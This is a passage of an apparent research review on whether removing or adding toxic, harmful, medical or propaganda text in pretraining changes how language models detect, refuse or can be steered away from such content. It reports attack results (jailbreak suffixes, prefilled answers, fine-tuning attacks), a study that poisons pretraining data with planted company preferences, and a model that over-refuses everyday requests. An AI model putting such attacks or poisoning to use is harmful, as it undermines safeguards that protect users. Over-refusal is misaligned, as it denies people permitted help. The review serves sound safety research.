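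Probes come closer to measuring separation. A probe is a simple linear classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether they represent a concept. It learns its own cut-off, so the model's tendency to answer yes doesn't affect it. The researchers trained one probe for each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the parts that pass information between words, using 8,960 Toxigen texts and holding back a fifth of them for testing. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the model trained with none.

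That is a small gain from adding billions of tokens of abusive text. The researchers put more weight on the best heads, since the 4chan model had more heads that were unusually good at detecting toxicity, and the later detoxification acts only on such heads. The interval is also too narrow, because it reflects how much the gain varies between heads in one pair of models and leaves out how much it would vary if the researchers trained another pair.

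They also looked at the 50 words closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They judged about 6 to be toxic in the C4 model and about 11 in the 4chan model, and took this as a sign that the 4chan model understood toxicity better. But the 4chan model's list includes "Jew" and "Jews" alongside "stupid" and "worst", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". The directions may therefore partly track who a text is about rather than whether it is toxic, a mistake Welbl and colleagues also found in toxicity classifiers.

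### Steering, and what it costs

The researchers' main detoxification method was steering, which shifts a model's activations along a chosen direction while it writes. They picked 30 attention heads and pushed their activations away from toxicity at three strengths. Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so a developer can turn it up, down or off. But strong steering damages the model's writing, because it affects other features that overlap with toxicity.

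They measured that damage as loss, which is how poorly the model predicts ordinary web text. A loss of 2.60 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, compared with about 18 at a loss of 2.88 and about 25 at 3.23. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, Toxigen and RealToxicityPrompts, and used Perspective to score the continuations from 0 to 100.

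| Training text and treatment | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, told to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
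| 10% 4chan, told to be respectful | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Comparing the two models at the same steering strength favors the 4chan model, because the same steering damages it more. Strong steering raised its loss to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the C4 model. Comparing them at about the same loss is fairer. On Toxigen prompts, the 4chan model with medium steering had a toxicity score of 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, less than half the C4 model's score of 19.8 with strong steering at a loss of 2.88.

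On RealToxicityPrompts, the same two rows show no benefit, with the C4 model scoring 13.3 and the 4chan model 14.3. With gentler steering, the 4chan model did better, at 20.1 against 24.8 for nearly the same loss, but its advantage was much smaller than on Toxigen. The researchers trained their probes on Toxigen text, so if the steering directions came from the same probes, the Toxigen prompts would be an easier test. Exposure probably did make this model easier to steer, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on the prompts.

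A plain instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content also worked better on the 4chan model than on the C4 model, and it barely increased the loss. On RealToxicityPrompts, it cut the 4chan model's toxicity from 46.1 to 24.8 but had no visible effect on the C4 model. This is perhaps the least surprising result in the table, since a model needs some idea of what toxic content is to follow an instruction to avoid it.

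### Fine-tuning instead of steering

Most developers rely on further training rather than steering, so the researchers tried two common kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers to favor the one raters preferred.

| 4chan share | Fine-tuning: Toxigen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: Toxigen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
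|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 26.2 | 33.9 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 25.8 | 27.5 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 25.8 | 26.9 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 26.4 | 29.3 | 16.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the models were almost equally toxic regardless of their pretraining data. This was still a large improvement for the 10% model, which had scored 49.5 on Toxigen prompts before fine-tuning. It started out more toxic than the C4 model and ended up less toxic by under two points.

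DPO made a much bigger difference. It hardly changed the C4 model, but it left the 10% model at 27.5 on Toxigen prompts and 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts, where its score was less than half the C4 model's. The two models had nearly the same loss (2.71 and 2.73). The researchers didn't explain why the toxic data helped DPO so much more than supervised fine-tuning. One possibility is that DPO trains a model to move away from certain answers, which may be easier if the model already represents what is wrong with them, whereas supervised fine-tuning only shows it good answers.

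### Why the benefit peaks

With steering, toxicity fell until the 4chan share reached 10% and then rose, though it stayed below the level of the C4 model. Two opposing effects could explain this curve. More exposure gives a model a clearer concept of toxicity, which makes toxicity easier to suppress, but also a stronger habit of writing toxic text, which needs more suppression. The toy experiment suggests that the first effect should weaken once toxicity is no longer a rare feature, because its entanglement can't fall much below that of ordinary features; the habit keeps growing. The researchers left the mechanism for future work.

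The 10% figure is not a precise optimum. DPO gave its lowest Toxigen score at 15%, and the differences between 10% and 15% are small enough to be noise. The researchers also chose the 10% model for their method after seeing the steering results, which tends to make the chosen setting look slightly better than it is. They say developers would have to find the right share for their own models by experiment.

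Detection was still improving at 25% toxic text, so a developer who wanted the best detector would add more toxic text than one who wanted a model whose output is least toxic.

The researchers also tried adversarial prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. These succeeded in 46% of 200 test cases for the steered C4 model and 38.5% for the steered 4chan model. A two-proportion test gives z ≈ 1.5, so chance could easily account for the gap.

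### Limits of the experiment

All of this comes from models with 1 billion parameters, trained on about a hundredth of the 2 trillion tokens used for the largest model that Merullo and colleagues studied. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models of various sizes on raw and filtered web text. Filtering helped small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters, if trained for long enough, predicted text best when nothing had been filtered out. Even documents with their words shuffled into random order eventually helped larger models, though they hurt the smallest one. The filters selected for quality and language rather than toxicity, so these results don't show that the benefit of toxic text grows with scale, but they do give a reason to expect the best share of 4chan in the training data to be different for a large model.

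The toxic text also came from an extreme source, 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where abuse is more concentrated and more uniform in style than on the web at large. Subtler or more varied toxic text might teach the concept better or worse. Adding the posts doesn't restore the borderline pages that a filter removes, so it isn't the reverse of filtering. Perspective scored all the output, so the results provide little evidence about hostility that it misses.

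In the table's untreated rows, where the models got no steering, instructions or further training, the 10% model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model. A company that runs its own model can make sure these treatments are always applied, but one that publishes the model's parameters can't. The finding that inspired the experiment, that later training leaves the mechanisms behind toxic output in place, is also a reason to worry about strengthening them.

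### What later studies add

No published study seems to have repeated the experiment. The closest thing to a challenge is *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which compared filtering with later training in four small models. For filtering, the study removed text that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25 and replaced it with clean text to keep the corpus the same size. It also tested its own method, which estimates which training tokens push a model toward toxic output and then penalizes the model for predicting them. The figures below give the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1, among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over many prompts.

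| Model | No measure | Filter | DPO without filter | Penalty | Penalty, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.557 | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.101 | 0.077 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.571 | 0.356 | 0.413 | 0.135 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.585 | 0.375 | 0.437 | 0.118 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.584 | 0.371 | 0.481 | 0.127 | 0.133 |

In every model, filtering alone worked better than leaving the toxic text in and applying DPO, though only barely in the smallest. The comparison was biased toward filtering, since Detoxify both filtered the data and scored the output. Still, the results favor filtering for a developer who will do only one of the two. They don't test the Harvard claim directly, because Coalson and colleagues never applied DPO to a filtered model.

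The last two columns come closer. DPO cut toxicity by 18% to 38% in the ordinary models, but by no more than 24% in the models trained with the penalty, and it slightly increased toxicity in the penalized Llama model. In all four cases, DPO was proportionally less effective in the penalized model. The Harvard researchers would expect this pattern, although the penalized models also had much less toxicity left to remove. They were still far less toxic than the others after DPO, so a developer might not care that they were harder to improve. They had also seen toxic text in training and learned to make it unlikely, which is quite different from never having seen it.

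Steering the penalized Pythia-1B away from toxicity made its output more toxic. Coalson and colleagues found the direction that separated toxic from harmless prompts and shifted the model's activations along it. Shifting away from toxicity made an ordinary model's output less toxic, but it raised the penalized model's toxicity score to 1.0, the maximum. The direction seems to have suppressed toxicity in the penalized model, so subtracting it removed that suppression. Developers therefore can't assume that a steering method designed for an ordinary model will be safe after an unusual form of pretraining.

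*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) removed the toxic or hateful sentences, 3.39% of the total, from a tiny corpus. This substantially reduced the model's social bias and slightly hurt its performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the performance loss came from having less text, while much of the reduction in bias came from removing toxicity. If the Harvard result applies here, the filtered model should be harder to correct later, but the experiment does not seem to have tested this.

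Whether developers leave correction until later should also depend on whether habits from pretraining survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about how AI systems behave, added during pretraining, still affected how well-behaved models were after post-training. Further fine-tuning on harmless tasks generally left the models about as misaligned as they were at the end of post-training. Toxic language is a different kind of habit, and the DPO results suggest that later training can reduce it a good deal, at least in a small model.

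Labels may offer some of the benefits of exposure with less raw abuse. In one of the Harvard team's comparisons, researchers had marked each post in the pretraining data as toxic or non-toxic and then prompted the model with the non-toxic label. This lowered toxicity on Toxigen prompts to 19.0 at a loss of 2.73, far better than the C4 model with medium steering, but it barely reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts (30.1).

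In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) took labeling further by inserting a verdict of safe or unsafe after every passage of up to about 100 words in the pretraining text, and ending the document after any unsafe passage. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models that had received only post-training for safety. They were also harder to trick into harmful answers, even though the pretraining data was educational web text that had already been filtered.

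Li and colleagues also tested this in an artificial world of invented drugs, where they could control what a model read. Some models never read which drug would cause a given harm, but they read about the drugs' side effects and could work backward. When attackers wrote the start of the answer, these models gave harmful advice 30.6% of the time. Adding safety verdicts to the same filtered text cut this to 7.6% without hurting answers to ordinary questions. Removing every mention of harmful outcomes also stopped the harmful advice, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73% to 54%. For manipulation, the equivalent would be to keep some manipulative text and label it as manipulative, much as a history lesson about a propaganda leaflet already does.

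In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of pretraining and found that the resulting ignorance was hard to undo. They suspect that exposure makes a model easier to correct only for broad tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which need no precise knowledge. Specialized facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents works. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it fits both their results and the toxicity results. Manipulation probably involves both broad tendencies and specialized facts, since guilt-tripping someone takes no special knowledge, while an elaborate investment fraud depends on details that a model may only learn by reading about them.

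## Models trained only on safe text, and models with a subject removed

The toxicity filters in the studies discussed so far left a good deal of toxic text in the corpus. Other researchers have filtered more strictly, either keeping only the web pages that classifiers rated as harmless or removing a whole subject, such as medicine, including its harmless pages. Their results appear to conflict. Models trained only on safe text were worse at refusing harmful requests, but some models trained on almost no medical text learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on plenty of it.

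Most of these tests measure refusal. Refusal overlaps with detection, because a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones to decline the right ones. But a model may represent a request as harmful and still comply. Refusal tests also don't measure whether someone could talk the model out of a well-founded answer, so they provide little evidence about resistance to manipulation.

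### Training on safe text alone

The evidence on safe-only pretraining comes from overlapping groups of researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. They gave each page the higher of two classifiers' scores because they preferred losing a harmless page to keeping a harmful one. Safe-only pretraining uses only the pages that score 0.

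This filter is broad. For example, it caught an image archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption described the photograph and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs, without endorsing anything. It would still be left out of a training set limited to safe text.

Maini and colleagues also looked for ways to use the harmful pages instead of discarding them, and made four kinds of material:

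- A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 so that they explained the dangers of what they described. The lynching caption became a conversation in which a mother answers her child's questions about the picture.
- It turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why.
- It turned those dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.
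- The researchers inserted a special marker into harmful text at about one position in twenty, so that the model would learn to predict the marker where text was harmful.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used these materials to study timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. Some models trained on the added materials from the start. Others trained on safe text only until 20% or 60% of the way through training, when the materials were added. The safe-only models never trained on them.

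Sam and colleagues tested the models after pretraining, after post-training that included practice in refusing, and after a short round of extra training on school maths problems. Even harmless training like this tends to undo some of what a model has learned about refusing. In the earlier experiments by Maini and colleagues, a model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with 1.6% of harmful requests after post-training and 38.8% after the maths training.

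With ordinary text generation, where the model picks each token from the ten most likely, the safe-only base model completed harmful prompts more often than any model that had read the materials. The safest base models started reading the materials after 20% or 60% of training. After post-training, the models that started partway through were again safer than the safe-only model, and after the maths training, the model that started at 20% did best.

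The ranking changed when the researchers used the markers while the model was writing. In this method, called SafeBeam, the model drafts several continuations at once, and the program drops the half most likely to lead to a marker. Models that had seen markers from the start were then the safest, presumably because they had the most time to learn what the marker means.

Sam and colleagues also attacked the models with strings of characters that a program had optimized to make each model begin its answer with "Sure". Under ordinary generation, the timing did not noticeably change how often these attacks succeeded. So although the safe-only model was worse at refusing plain requests, it was apparently no more vulnerable to these attacks.

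### Whether the safe-only models could tell harmful text apart

The probe results relate more closely to detection. Sam and colleagues trained a probe on each model's final-layer activations, using 500 safe and 500 harmful web pages, and measured how well it separated safe from harmful pages it had not been trained on. The probe did better on models that had started training on the materials earlier. This effect was slight without the markers and much larger with them.

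The larger effect is weaker evidence because the probe's labels came from the same harmfulness scale that decided where the markers went. A model trained with markers had therefore spent its pretraining learning to predict something very close to the probe's labels. The version without markers is a better test of how reading about harmful things affects detection, and there the gain was small. That gain also came from rewritten text that explains harmful material, since these models had not read the original pages either.

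The refusal results offer a second hint about detection. Models that read the materials from the start or after 20% of training were slightly more willing to answer harmless requests than models that started later or never read them. The 20% model also refused more harmful requests than the safe-only model. If the safe-only model had only become less inclined to refuse, it would have refused fewer requests of both kinds. Its results look more like a lower d', meaning that it separated harmful from harmless requests less well, although the difference on harmless requests was slight.

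Safe-only training did little damage to general ability, with the possible exception of factual knowledge:

| When the added materials began | Average of seven tests | Trivia questions | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| After 20% of training | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| After 60% of training | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never (safe-only) | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

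The safe-only model answered about half as many trivia questions correctly as the model that read the materials throughout. This fits Maini and colleagues' warning that training on a safe subset risks losing facts. But the rewritten text was also more carefully written than much of the web, and Sam and colleagues credit its quality for the better scores. The 60% model scored no higher on trivia than the safe-only model, even though it read the materials for the last 40% of its training.

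### What the comparison leaves mixed together

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models given the added material earlier also got more of it, so timing and quantity changed together. They argue that quantity can't explain everything, because the models given the most were not consistently the safest. That is a reasonable answer to their question, which was when to start adding the material.

The comparison between the safe-only model and the others doesn't help much with the question of what filtering removes. The safe-only model was trained on no harmful text, but also on no refusals or moral lessons. The other models were trained to decline harmful requests over hundreds of billions of tokens, and the test measured that same behavior, so this training alone could explain a gap between them. None of the models were trained on the harmful pages in their original form, so the study can't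 show whether including those pages would have helped.

Maini and colleagues had made the missing comparison a year earlier. They pretrained one model on ordinary web text and another only on pages that scored 0. For further models, they added their materials to the safe text one kind at a time. All the models went through the same post-training and then the same maths training. The figures are the share of harmful requests each model complied with after the maths training.

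| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Safe pages only | 43.8% |
| Safe pages and rewritten harmful pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 23.0% |

(The last figure is 23.0% in their chart but 20.0% in their text.)

After the maths training, the model trained with filtering alone complied with harmful requests five percentage points more often than the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues concluded that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them. This is the most direct evidence that removing harmful text weakens refusal, but the gap between the two models is modest and the test is harsh. The ordinary model had complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests before the maths training, so the table mostly measures how well safety training survives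 later training on something else. That may depend on more than whether the model can recognize a harmful request.

*Deep Ignorance* reports its own attacks on models from Maini and colleagues. Variants of the filtered model did not consistently withstand fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered models, and they were also vulnerable to prompts that contained worked examples of bad behavior. These results support the claim that removing harmful pages does not by itself make a model safer, but they don't establish that removal makes a model less safe.

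Adding the rewritten pages to the safe text cut compliance by ten points, about twice as much as filtering had raised it. The resulting model complied less than the one trained on the original pages. In this experiment, text that described harmful things with some explanation prepared the model better than the harmful text itself. A developer who removes the original pages but keeps good descriptions of them may lose nothing on this measure.

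### Removing medicine

The other line of research removes knowledge instead of harmful writing. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of neighboring parts of biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects such as bioweapons because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

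They compared a document filter, which drops a whole page when a classifier judges it to be medical, with a token filter, which removes only the medical words and phrases from a page. The token filter is better suited to the web, where medical text is spread widely. Only about 23% of the pages in their corpus contained no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of pages as medical, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical.

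Rathi and Radford tried two kinds of token filter. With masking, the model reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical word, so the model never reads it.

Models trained with either kind of filtering scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss on subjects unrelated to medicine. Rathi and Radford asked a model trained with masking how adults usually get botulism, and its answer listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

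The effect grew with the size of the model. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found the same growth with size when viral proteins were removed from the training data of protein models. Rathi and Radford also found that waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it roughly ten times less effective.

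Although the filtered models knew little about medicine, they were only slightly worse than the ordinary models at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford tested this with a probe that sorted tokens into medical and non-medical. The smallest models trained with token filtering lagged the most, and the gap closed as the models got larger.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

Rathi and Radford then tested refusal. They took their 1.8-billion-parameter models, which had already had some training in conversation, and trained them to decline common health questions in one sentence while answering everyday requests normally. They repeated this training three times with different random seeds and tested the models on questions they had not seen. The models differed a good deal:

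- The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the ordinary model, and it refused everyday requests no more often.
- The model trained with masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the ordinary model, and it also left everyday requests alone.
- The model trained with document filtering refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

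The most thorough filter gave the best control, and the coarser document filter, which removed less medical text, gave the worst. Rathi and Radford do not fully explain why document filtering failed. It may leave many stray medical words in pages about other things, so that the model has seen those words but has not read enough about them to treat them as one subject.

The document-filtered model's failure to treat the two kinds of request differently also depended on how the models were trained to refuse, so filtering documents does not inevitably cause it. In a second version of the experiment, the models learned to answer medical questions with a single special token that stands for a refusal. The model trained with token removal again did much better than the ordinary one. The document-filtered model still lagged slightly, but this time it rarely refused everyday requests.

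Rathi and Radford call the success of token removal surprising because other research suggested that filtering makes refusal harder to teach. They cite Longpre and colleagues for that claim in one place, and elsewhere for the narrower claim that filtering makes models worse at classifying toxic text. The study supports only the narrower claim. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned models to label toxic text and counted how often models wrote it, but they did not train any model to refuse. Sam and colleagues similarly cite the Harvard experiment with 4chan data as evidence that safe-only data makes models more likely to comply with harmful requests, but the difference it found on such requests was small enough to be chance.

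A model can get better at refusing questions about a subject while getting worse at detecting that subject. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions more reliably than the ordinary model, but its activations separated medical from other text slightly less well.

### Unseen words and unseen uses

Rathi and Radford reconcile their result with the toxicity studies by looking at what each task requires. To refuse medical questions, a model that has read no medicine only needs to learn to decline when it sees unfamiliar words like "thrombus", without knowing what they mean.

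Toxic language is much harder to learn to recognize because it can consist entirely of common words. "Go back where you came from" can be an insult or good advice to a lost hiker. A model trained on filtered text has read those words many times but has seldom seen them used as an insult. To classify the sentence, the model has to recognize an unfamiliar use of familiar words.

Rathi and Radford tested one consequence of this idea. If filtered models recognize medical text only because it is unfamiliar, they should have trouble telling one kind of medical text from another, since all of it is equally unfamiliar. They trained probes to tell neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Models trained with token filtering did substantially worse than both the ordinary model and models trained with document filtering. All the models were about equally good at telling either kind of paper from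 non-medical text.

This limits how useful the model's ignorance is. A developer could train such a model to decline every medical question, but could not easily train it to answer questions about migraines while declining questions about viruses. Rathi and Radford make the same point and add that refusing is still enough when the model has no answer.

The test supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. They ran it on models of 61 million parameters, the smallest in the main experiments. On probes for recognizing medicine in general, the gap between filtered and ordinary models closed as the models got larger, and it might close here too. They also didn't test toxic text, so the claim that familiar words make toxicity harder to recognize remains an inference from other people's results.

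Another reason for caution about the refusal result is that Rathi and Radford checked refusals only on health questions and everyday requests. If a model refuses medical questions because the subject is unfamiliar, it might also refuse harmless questions about other subjects it has rarely read about, such as medieval falconry. It would still look well controlled on their test, despite having learned nothing about medicine except that it is unfamiliar.

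### Filtered facts in the prompt

Ignorance of a subject also doesn't stop a model from using text about it. *Deep Ignorance* describes models of 6.9 billion parameters trained without most of the text about biological threats. They were tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The questions were hard for non-experts unless they had the abstract, which made the answers trivial. The filtered models did badly from memory but well when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering had removed stored facts but left the models able to read about the subject and reason from what they read. A separate kind of safety training, which disrupts a model's activations when the forbidden subject comes up, stopped the models from answering even with the abstract. No defense withstood attackers who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

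The strict version of that filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Many of those documents must have been ordinary biology, but the researchers observed no decline in unrelated abilities. They trained every model on the same amount of text, so the filtered models' ignorance of the removed subject could not have come from training on less text.

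Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has tried the same approach on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed pages that a classifier rated as harmful and added other pages to keep the corpora the same size. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the ordinary model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered model 5.8 points above it. The filter had removed a third of a rather small amount of knowledge:

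(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

The filtered model showed no significant drop in other abilities. The study did not test whether the model could recognize or refuse a dangerous question, so the result concerns only what the model knows.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers is more useful for anyone thinking of filtering text by how it is written. A classifier that prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored best on test documents they had generated, with an F1 of 0.96. But when they used it as a second check on pages that their main classifier had flagged, filtering stopped working, and the trained model's knowledge of weapons rose slightly. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. The propaganda classifier from Jose and colleagues could fail on a web crawl for the same reason.

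### A subject and a manner of writing

Medicine and biological weapons are subjects, while toxicity and most kinds of manipulation are ways of writing. This difference affects how a filter finds the text, what the model can still do after the text is removed, and how easily later training can correct the model.

A subject usually has its own vocabulary. That is why the filter in *Deep Ignorance* could start with a blocklist of terms, and why Rathi and Radford could remove the medical text from a page and keep the rest. A manner of writing uses the same words as other text, with slurs as the main exception. Each token in "go back where you came from" is harmless alone, so it would be hard to say which ones a token filter should remove.

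Removing a subject takes away facts that a model can't easily reconstruct, such as the cause of botulism, which nobody could work out from cookery pages and crime novels. But a model that has never read a hateful post has still read about anger, contempt and exclusion, and knows every word it would need to write one. Removal achieves little in such a case. The safe-only base model in Sam and colleagues' experiment had read almost nothing that the classifiers labeled harmful, yet it completed harmful prompts more often than the other models. These tests count an attempt to comply as a failure, and a model needs much less knowledge to attempt a harmful task than to succeed at it.

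A model can also learn more from traces of a subject or style than their quantity suggests. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, picked up some basic French from short French passages in English pages. A model might learn about abusive writing in the same way, from pages that quote abuse to condemn it. If a filter kept such pages, the model would then know more about abusive writing than the small number of quotations suggests.

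The explanation in *Deep Ignorance*, which distinguishes broad tendencies from precise knowledge, leads to much the same predictions as Rathi and Radford's, because precise facts tend to come with technical words. The predictions would differ for a topic like tax evasion, which takes exact know-how but uses the ordinary vocabulary of accounting. If the *Deep Ignorance* explanation is right, filtering should work well, because the knowledge comes from a small number of pages. Rathi and Radford's explanation implies that a filtered model should have trouble recognizing requests for help with tax evasion, because the wording would be familiar. Neither group tested a case like this.

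The toxicity results fit Rathi and Radford's explanation less well than they suggest. If models struggle with familiar words used in unfamiliar ways, filtering should weaken detection most on subtle hostility that contains no slurs. But the strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried on C4 barely lowered detection on Toxigen, which consists of such text, and lowered it most on DynaHate. This comparison is imperfect because DynaHate's adversarial examples may also use ordinary words in misleading ways, and fine-tuning may have taught the models the subtle cases in Toxigen. Still, the explanation needs to be tested on toxic text before anyone relies on it.

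Rathi and Radford, like Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, suggest that filtering could also reduce the risk of models that work against their developers. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception and sabotage, which might make a model less capable of such behavior and less inclined to it. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to several similar plans, including filters that shift a model's general character. Papers about deception have their own vocabulary, so a filter could probably find them much as it finds medical text. General character is closer to a manner of writing, and Rathi and Radford's own reasoning about toxicity gives less reason to expect filtering to work there. Neither group tested whether a model filtered in these ways could still recognize deception by someone else.

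## Training experiments with propaganda, partisan and abusive text

A few researchers have trained models on text such as fake news, partisan news and posts from abusive communities, which is closer to manipulation than toxic or medical text is. No published study seems to have measured how well a model detects or resists manipulation after manipulative text was removed from its pretraining data or mixed in from the start.

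Two recent studies trained models on slanted text, but they measured what the models say or prefer, not whether they recognize or resist manipulation. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an existing model additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. This was part of a larger project, which concluded that such media influence how models talk about politics. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, small models were trained from scratch on web text that included a small number of comments favoring one company over its rival. The models came to prefer that company, though instruction tuning removed more of the preference in larger models.

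Three other teams also continued pretraining a finished model, and tested detection. They trained BERT (a 2018 Google model) or RoBERTa (a 2019 successor with more training text) on the new text, fine-tuned it on labeled examples, and compared it with a copy that had skipped the new text. Both models learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They can label text but can't hold a conversation, so these experiments provide no evidence about resistance.

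### Fake and hyperpartisan news

The closest study to a direct test is an entry in a 2020 competition to find propaganda in news articles. In *UPB at SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Paraschiv, Cercel and Dascalu (2020) suspected that propaganda relies on vocabulary and word combinations that a general corpus does not capture, so they trained BERT further on 8.5 million fake or suspicious news articles and 750,000 articles from a hyperpartisan news corpus. They then fine-tuned it on the competition's 371 labeled articles, holding some back for validation.

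In one task, the models had to mark the passages that contained propaganda. The researchers gave them the articles split into either paragraphs or single sentences. In the table, precision is the share of the marked text that was propaganda, recall is the share of the propaganda that the model marked, and F1 combines the two.

| Model and input | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, paragraphs | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
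| BERT with extra training, paragraphs | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| BERT, sentences | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| BERT with extra training, sentences | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The extra training raised F1 by nine points with paragraphs but made no difference with sentences. In both cases the model found more of the propaganda but also wrongly marked more text as propaganda, as would happen if it had only become more likely to apply that label. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model with extra training, using paragraphs, beat plain BERT using sentences on both precision and recall. But some of the nine points probably come from applying the label more often, which helped F1 because plain BERT had applied it too rarely with paragraphs.

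These scores come from the competition's development articles, which entrants could use to choose between designs. On the final test articles, the best version scored 0.46 and came fifth out of 36 teams. Its precision (0.59) was higher than its recall (0.38), the reverse of the development result. Paraschiv and colleagues did not report plain BERT's score on the test articles, so the gain over plain BERT is unconfirmed there.

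The other task was to identify which of fourteen techniques a marked passage used. The extra training raised the overall score on the development articles from 0.55 to 0.57. When the researchers gave rare techniques extra weight in fine-tuning, the extra training lowered the score from 0.54 to 0.52. The model with extra training did better than plain BERT on only five of the fourteen techniques. It did worse on appeals to fear (0.28 against 0.37) and slightly worse on loaded language (0.70 against 0.71).

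Extra training on millions of fake and partisan news articles barely improved BERT's detection of whataboutism and the straw man, which the competition treated as one category. Plain BERT scored 0.05 on this category and the model with extra training scored 0.06, while the competition's best team reached 0.25. Human annotators also struggle with these techniques. BERT had only 108 labeled examples to learn from, which may have been too few for any benefit from the extra training to appear.

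The development and test articles also came from the same competition, so the results do not show how the detector would do on other kinds of text. *Cross-Domain Learning for Classifying Propaganda in Online Contents* (2020) criticizes earlier work for relying on tests like this, whose texts closely match the training texts.

### Posts from banned communities

In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They made 100 passes over about 43 million tokens and called the resulting model HateBERT. Only about 17% of the posts contained a word from a list of strongly offensive terms, so a word-list filter would have missed most of them.

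The extra training changed what the model would write. BERT's three most likely words to complete the sentence "Women are …" were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's were all insults.

Caselli and colleagues tested detection on three collections of human-labeled tweets. The first is labeled for offensive language of any kind, including stray swearing. The second has the same tweets, relabeled only for abuse aimed at a person or group. The third has different tweets, labeled for hate speech against migrants and women. They fine-tuned each model on one collection and tested it on all three. The scores below average the F1 for problem tweets and the F1 for harmless ones.

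| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | Offensive language | 0.803 | 0.809 |
| Offensive language | Abuse | 0.726 | 0.750 |
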